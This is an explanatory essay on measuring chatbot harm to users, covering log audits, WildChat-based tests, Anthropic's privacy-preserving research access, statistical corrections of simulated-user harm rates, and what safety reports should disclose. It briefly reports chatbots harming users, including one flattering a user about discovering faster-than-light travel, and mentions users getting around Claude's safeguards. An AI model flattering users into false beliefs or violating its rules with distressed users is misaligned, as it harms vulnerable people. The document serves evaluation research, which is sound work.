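Even a complete transcript doesn't record what happens to the user after the conversation. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish a system's immediate output from its later consequences for people, and argue that measuring those consequences requires testing in the field. The logs from harmed users came with descriptions of what had happened to them, but without official diagnoses or measured health outcomes. A company that has only the text may be unable to tell whether a user recovered or died.

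Audits can also miss people who leave early. The Ash audit included only conversations with at least three messages. If someone confided a suicidal thought, read one bad reply and closed the app, the conversation would have had only two messages, and the audit would have excluded the kind of failure it was meant to detect. Stamatis and colleagues don't say how many conversations this rule removed.

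Other cases are in the records, but nobody finds them. A filter for suicide risk won't pick up a user who is starving or losing touch with reality. OpenAI has tried a broader search, in which judge models look for past conversations where the user's mood deteriorated, then check whether ChatGPT did something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. The search can find problems that no one had thought to define, but it will probably miss people who are happy about what is harming them, such as a user who is thrilled that a chatbot has congratulated them on discovering faster-than-light travel.

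Records of real conversations also leave out users who didn't agree to share their data. The Ash audit covers only people who opted in. Williams and colleagues left out users who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. They also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and Temporary Chats, which people may choose because a subject is sensitive. If 60% of conversations are available, and suicide risk appears in 1% of those and 3% of the rest, the true share is 1.8%. Reading more of the available conversations won't reveal that. Checking a forecast after release doesn't help either, because OpenAI checks it against the same limited traffic.

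### Who can look

Most researchers can't test on recent conversations, because companies keep them private. Sheahan and Carroll (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, 2026) used WildChat instead, regenerating the last reply in about 100,000 of its conversations. The resulting rates of misbehaviour were, on average, within a factor of about three of those in real ChatGPT use. For six kinds of misbehaviour related to tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the other kinds.

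Tests on WildChat conversations also ranked models in nearly the same order as Petri, the tool with simulated users, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across 11 models from several companies. This is some of the best evidence that tests with simulated users can rank models correctly, though both methods may mostly be picking up common faults such as made-up facts. WildChat is less suitable for studying people in distress, because its users knew that their conversations would become public, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

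In 2026 Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR study private conversations indirectly, according to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Each team wrote questions for Claude to answer about some 250,000 conversations and received only counts and short descriptions of groups of similar conversations. Anthropic could remove material on grounds such as privacy or misuse, but had no say over the conclusions. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed.

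The same protections limit what the researchers can learn about rare harms, because the system drops any group with too few users or conversations. A serious harm that affected only a few people would not appear in the results. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum substantially. It also withheld descriptions of how people got around Claude's safeguards, which would be the most useful details for comparing red-teamers with real attackers.

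The outside teams also could not check Claude's answers against the conversations. Anthropic warns that Claude will find a fault in every conversation if a question requires one, and that Claude's descriptions sometimes overstate safety problems. Correcting for this would require a random sample of conversations that clinicians could read in full, as the Ash team had. Moore and colleagues propose secure repositories where independent researchers could study anonymised cases of harm. If outside clinicians could read even a few hundred conversations there, they could roughly estimate how often a judge raises false alarms, though probably not how many cases it misses.

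## Correcting a simulated harm rate with a small sample of real cases

A few hundred real conversations are usually too few to measure a harm rate precisely, but they can help correct a simulated one. A tester who knows only how common each kind of user is can correct the mix of users in the test. To correct for differences between how simulated and real users behave, the tester also needs outcomes from real people.

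### Reweighting

Reweighting replaces each kind of user's share of the test with that kind's real share *w*, and keeps the harm rate *q* that the test found for it:

reweighted rate = Σ*wq*

This removes composition error but not behaviour error, as in the earlier example with direct and indirect askers. The method is accurate only if simulated users of each kind come to harm as often as real users of that kind.

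Reweighting also needs enough conversations of every kind. It can't account for a kind of user that the test left out, and a large weight on a small group makes the estimate unstable. Suppose a test has 800 direct askers with a harm rate of 1% and 200 indirect askers with a rate of 3%, but the real shares are 20% and 80%. The reweighted rate has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. With 200 direct and 800 indirect askers, the standard error would be half that. Since simulated conversations are cheap, running more of the underrepresented kind is usually better than giving a few of them a large weight.

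The real shares can be harder to measure than the harm rates. Kwan and colleagues had to count people in waiting rooms to estimate how many patients each clinician saw. If a company uses a judge model to sort its chatbot's conversations into kinds, the judge's mistakes will make the shares wrong.

### Comparing people and simulated users on the same scenarios

To correct for behaviour, a tester first runs simulated users through a large set of scenarios. People then go through a random subset of the same scenarios, and the tester compares the results one scenario at a time:

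corrected rate = simulated rate on all scenarios + average of (real − simulated) on the subset

Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to many other statistics, and machine-learning researchers now use that name for the method. The estimate is right on average however biased the simulation is, because the formula adds the bias once and subtracts it once.

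In an invented example, simulated users come to harm 6% of the time across 20,000 scenarios. People try 100 of these scenarios, chosen at random, with several conversations for each. They come to harm 9% of the time, while simulated users come to harm 7% of the time on the same 100. The corrected rate is 6% + (9% − 7%), or 8%. This is lower than 9% because the 100 scenarios were slightly more dangerous than average for simulated users, and so probably for people too.

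If the differences between real and simulated results have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 20/√100, or 2 points. The 20,000 simulated results add almost nothing to this error. Using the 100 real results alone, with a standard deviation of 25 points, would give an estimate of 9% and a standard error of 2.5 points. The 95% interval would run from about 4% to 14%, compared with 4% to 12% after the correction. To match the corrected estimate's precision with real results alone, the tester would need about 156 scenarios.

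The gain in precision depends on how closely simulated and real results correlate across scenarios. Simulated users can be harmed far less often than real people and still be useful, as long as the scenarios that are worse for them are also worse for people. If real and simulated results have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, their differences have a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). The 20 points in the example correspond to a correlation of 0.68. If the correlation is below 0.5, the corrected estimate is less precise than one based on the real results alone.

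*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that avoids this loss by giving the simulation a weight λ:

tuned rate = real rate on the subset − λ × (simulated rate on the subset − simulated rate on all scenarios)

Setting λ to 1 applies the full correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulation. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, and a well-chosen one makes it at least as precise as the real results alone. With many simulations, the best weight is roughly the average rise in the real rate, in points, for each one-point rise in the simulated rate. In the example, this weight is 0.68, which gives an estimate of 8.3%. The table shows standard errors in percentage points for the same 100 scenarios. The real results alone would give a standard error of 2.5 points.

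| Correlation between real and simulated results | Full correction | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.68 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of real cases needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.68 reduces the number by about 46%, so 54 real cases would be enough where 100 would otherwise be needed. The formulas behind the rule become noticeably less accurate with fewer than 20 real cases.

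The study of medical advice by Bean and colleagues suggests that the gain might be modest. Simulated patients predicted little about which scenarios people would find difficult, so the best weight for the simulated results would be about a quarter for choosing a level of care and possibly zero for naming the condition.

### How much simulation has saved

The closest worked example comes from robotics. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm pick up about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items, and had a simulated arm pick up digital copies. In one experiment, the real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and using the simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. In another, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%.

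In a third experiment, the arm started only from positions where it did well with most objects. The correlation between simulated and real results was about −0.05, and the simulation did not reduce the number of real trials needed. A chatbot that rarely fails could pose the same problem, because its results would vary little between scenarios and give the simulation little to predict.

Badithela and colleagues also averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different starting positions for each real run. A chatbot tester can similarly run each scenario many times and average the results. The outcome of a single simulated conversation depends partly on chance, so averaging usually raises the correlation between simulated and real results without requiring more people.

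Savings have been smaller in studies of human behaviour. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions. In two social surveys with 100 human responses each, the gain was at most 14%. Better simulators may help, but people often answer the same question differently on different days, which limits how well any simulator can predict their answers.

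Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher who has collected enough human data to measure the bias could do just as well using those data alone. For a single overall harm rate, they often could. The correction is more attractive when each real case is very expensive, as when clinicians have to supervise every conversation.

### Errors that differ between kinds of case

A single overall correction can be accurate on average but wrong for almost every type of task. In the shop tasks that Seshadri and colleagues studied, simulation overestimated the agent's success by 4.8 points overall but underestimated it on the hardest tasks. Subtracting 4.8 points from every estimate would make the estimate for the hardest tasks less accurate.

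A tester can instead estimate the bias separately for each kind of case. In the running example, splitting 100 scenarios evenly among ten kinds leaves ten of each, which raises the standard error of each correction from 2 points to about 6. A tester can also fit a model that predicts the bias from features of the scenario, but Hullman and colleagues warn that such a model can overfit, meaning that it can match chance patterns in the small human sample.

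The correction is more precise when more of the real cases come from scenarios where the difference between real and simulated results varies most. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 30 points in half of the scenarios and 10 in the other half. Splitting 100 real cases equally between the halves gives the corrected rate a standard error of 2.2 points, while taking 75 from the first half and 25 from the second gives 2.0. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes predicting these standard deviations from earlier studies that had both human and simulated answers, so that a researcher can plan a new survey without a pilot.

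### Why conversations are hard to correct

A robot can reach for the same cup from the same position in a laboratory and in a simulation, but a simulated conversation can't exactly match a real one because each message depends on the last reply. Two users who start with the same headache will soon be having different conversations. A tester can therefore pair real and simulated conversations only by scenario. This looser matching makes the differences between paired results more variable, so the estimate is less precise but not biased. Without any pairing, the simulations can't make the estimate more precise.

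The corrected rate also applies only to the scenarios in the set. In the example, 8% is the rate to expect if real people went through all 20,000 scenarios. If the mix of scenarios is wrong, the tester still has to reweight them, and the correction does not account for any kind of user missing from the set.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) also assumes that the real and simulated cases come from the same population and that nobody used the real cases to build the simulator.

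The first assumption often fails because study participants differ from the people a tester cares about. Hullman and colleagues describe a "doubly robust" method that also reweights the participants. It remains valid if either the model of who took part or the model of the outcomes is right. Both could be wrong if people who avoid studies differ in a way nobody recorded.

#### Rare harms

Suppose simulated users come to harm in 0.3% of the 20,000 scenarios. Real people then try 100 of those scenarios, and neither they nor the simulated users come to harm in any of the 100. The real and simulated results never differ, so the corrected rate is still 0.3%, and the usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 0.4%. That interval is far too narrow, because seeing no harm in 100 real cases is compatible with a real rate of up to about 3%.

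*Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports a similar problem with a method that chooses which cases to check as it goes. On a dataset of rare events, its intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have. More data would help, but Kaur calculates that ruling out a rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent clean trials.

A tester can use people more efficiently by oversampling the scenarios that look dangerous in simulation and giving each of those results less weight. Hullman and colleagues describe a version of the correction for samples like this, where the tester knows each scenario's chance of being chosen. A simulated harm rate of 0.3% means that simulated users are harmed in 60 of the 20,000 scenarios. Suppose people try all 60, plus 400 of the remaining 19,940, and are harmed in 30 of the 60. If they are harmed in none of the 400, the estimated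 rate is 0.15%. If they are harmed in one of the 400, it is 0.40%, because each of the 400 represents about 50 scenarios. The estimate still depends heavily on the failures that simulation missed. Oversampling also deliberately exposes people to the scenarios most likely to harm them.

#### The next group and the next model

Collecting new human data for every test is expensive, so testers will want to reuse old corrections. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) tested this with opinion surveys, comparing six simulators' answers with real answers to 60 questions in 12 countries. Zerhoudi estimated the bias for each answer in seven of the countries and subtracted it in the other five, which reduced the average error there from 19.4 percentage points to 12.9. Subtracting the bias found for unrelated questions instead raised the error to 24.6 points.

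The correction worked best on questions where the simulators had made similar errors in all seven countries. The error fell by 12.3 points on the third of the questions with the most consistent bias, but by only 1.9 points on the third with the least consistent bias. Someone with several old corrections can therefore check whether they are similar before applying them to a new group. But survey answers are simpler than conversations, and none of these questions measured harm.

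A correction may carry over less well to a new chatbot than to a new country. Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice when users leave out a symptom. Simulated users seldom leave one out, so the simulated harm rate is 7% while the real rate is 9%. A new chatbot asks for missing symptoms, and both rates are 5%. Adding the old two-point correction would raise the new estimate to 7% and hide half of the improvement.

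*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related problem in simulators trained on records of conversations with one agent. Developers often label these conversations afterwards, for example by whether the user became frustrated. But the agent helped to cause that frustration, so the simulator learns the agent's effect as if it were a trait of the user. The paper proves that the simulator's results can rapidly become less stable when the agent changes, and proposes a training method that avoids the problem. Even with a better simulator, a tester needs some new human results to check whether an old correction still applies.

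### When people cannot take part

When exposing the people at risk would be unethical, researchers can look for evidence that is safer to collect, but each substitute requires an assumption.

Consenting adults could play a troubled teenager, or talk to the chatbot about a past crisis of their own under a clinician's supervision. The correction then assumes that they react as a real teenager in trouble or someone currently in crisis would.

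Researchers could also measure a milder outcome, such as how often volunteers and simulated users accept bad advice about removing a stain. This assumes that simulated users differ from real people by the same amount for trivial advice as for dangerous advice, which is doubtful. Someone may follow a cleaning tip without thinking but hesitate before changing a dose of medicine.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty with *surrogate endpoints*, outcomes they measure in place of the one that matters, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) apply the theory of surrogate endpoints to simulated responses in tests that compare two versions of a product. They conclude that such tests give correct results "only by assumption", and that researchers should check the assumptions before relying on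 the results. Long-term harm adds another step, because a simulated user's reaction may have to predict a real user's reaction, which then has to predict how that person is doing months later.

Using past records avoids exposing anyone to new risk. In *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations*, Maiorano (2026) compared the problems that simulated customers reported with those in app reviews, customer-support tweets and software bug reports. One measure scored overlap from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning identical distributions of problems. The score for reviews of the Indonesian app Gojek was 0 when a program matched keywords and 0.128 when it compared meanings. The meaning-based scores were also unstable when Maiorano resampled the data. Maiorano recommends the comparison only for catching gross mismatches and says it doesn't show whether simulated customers would succeed at the same tasks as real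 ones.

Records of harm could also help identify what simulated tests leave out. If users in documented cases often return to the same chatbot for months and simulated users never do, the test clearly omits an important pattern of use. Using the records to correct a harm rate would also require the people in them to resemble those who never complained, sued or appeared in the news.

### How wrong would the simulation have to be?

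A tester with no usable human data can still work out how large the bias would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the simulated harm rate, *s*, is below *L*, the highest rate the tester would accept. The chatbot is still acceptable unless the real rate is more than *L*/*s* times the simulated rate. If *s* is 1% and *L* is 3%, the real rate would have to be more than three times the simulated rate to change the decision.

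Errors found elsewhere give some idea of how large the error could be. In the shop and airline tasks that Zhou and colleagues studied, the agent failed with people 1.6 times as often as with the simulator that gave it the best results. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, people failed to name a relevant condition about 1.7 times as often as simulated patients did. A conclusion that would hold despite an error of a factor of three would hold despite errors of this size. But OpenAI's forecast for the calculator fault, which replayed real conversations, was too low by a factor of about 20, so a margin of three is not very reassuring for rare failures.

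The same calculation works for users the test left out. If the chatbot fails in half of their conversations and in 1% of the rest, the overall failure rate exceeds 3% once their conversations make up more than about 4% of the real total. People who know the users may be able to judge whether 4% is plausible, even if nobody knows the true share.

This calculation shows how much a conclusion depends on the simulation being right, but it can't produce a corrected rate. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometrics paper, recommends collecting at least some responses from real people and treats simulated subjects as a way to amplify those responses rather than fully replace them.

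### Checking a ranking with people

Someone who only wants to know which of several chatbots is safest may not need an accurate harm rate for any of them. When people repeat some of the simulated tasks to check how the chatbots rank, Zhou and colleagues advise including every subject area and both easy and hard tasks. The report should state whether the ranking and the main conclusions held.

A bias that is the same for every system cancels out when systems are compared, but Zerhoudi's surveys suggest that comparing can reduce error only slightly. Comparing two countries removed the part of the bias that was the same across countries, but the average error fell only from 19.9 points to 16.6. Zerhoudi notes that a simulator's bias might vary too much between chatbots to cancel, and that researchers have to test this.

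Small errors can also distort a comparison if they affect one side more than the other. Hullman and colleagues describe an experiment with artificial data in which a model's labels were 90% accurate. A statistical analysis using those labels gave an estimate that was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Using several simulators doesn't remove the need for people. In Zerhoudi's study, 58% of the variation in error was common to all six simulators, so they often agreed on a wrong answer. Their disagreement still helped in choosing what to check first. When Zerhoudi set aside the 20% of comparisons on which the simulators disagreed most, the share of wrong answers fell from 63.7% to 54.8%, counting only comparisons with a clear verdict.

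The human sample may also be too small to confirm which chatbot is more harmful. Suppose people come to harm in 8% of 100 scenarios with one chatbot and 5% with another. If the difference between the chatbots has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across scenarios, the 3-point gap has a standard error of 2.5 points and could easily be due to chance. Confirming a true gap of that size would take at least 267 scenarios. Rarer harms require much larger samples. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%.

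A report therefore needs a third verdict, "unresolved", besides "the order held" and "the order changed". Zerhoudi set an acceptable error of up to 10 points in advance, then used confidence intervals to judge each comparison. Of 14,388 comparisons, 20% were clearly within the margin, 32% were clearly outside it, and 48% were unresolved. An unresolved ranking remains unconfirmed even if the chatbots happened to finish in the same order when tested with people.

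### What a report should disclose

Kaur proposes a reporting template for red-team tests in which no harm appeared. Much of it also applies to tests with simulated users, which need some further details. A reader would need to know:

- Who or what played the user. For a language model this means the exact version and settings. For people, it means how the researchers recruited and paid them and how closely they resembled the people at risk.
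- The stand-ins' full instructions, including when they could stop and whether the instructions named the failure that the test was looking for.
- Which population the result should describe, where the mix of cases came from, and which users or requests the test left out.
- How the stand-ins compared with people, on which scenarios and with which version of the chatbot. The report should give the size and direction of the gap for each kind of case. If nobody made the comparison, it should say so and state how large a bias would reverse the conclusion.
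- The exact number of harmful results and the total, both counted in the same unit, and how many of the trials were independent.
- The strongest claim that the evidence supports.

Safety disclosures often omit counts, even though they are easy to publish. Kaur reviewed nine disclosures from AI companies and found only one result with both an exact number of harmful cases and an exact total. Even exact counts can be incomplete. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported problems with four of 328 prompts, but the company had generated five responses to each prompt. A reader can't tell how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which matters because users receive individual responses.

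The claim should cover only the kinds of people, scenarios and chatbot version that the evidence covers. If the people in the invented example were adult volunteers, the report could say that harm would probably occur in 4% to 12% of conversations between similar volunteers and that version of the chatbot across the 20,000 scenarios. Applying this range to teenagers or to the next version would require new data or an assumption that the report states openly.
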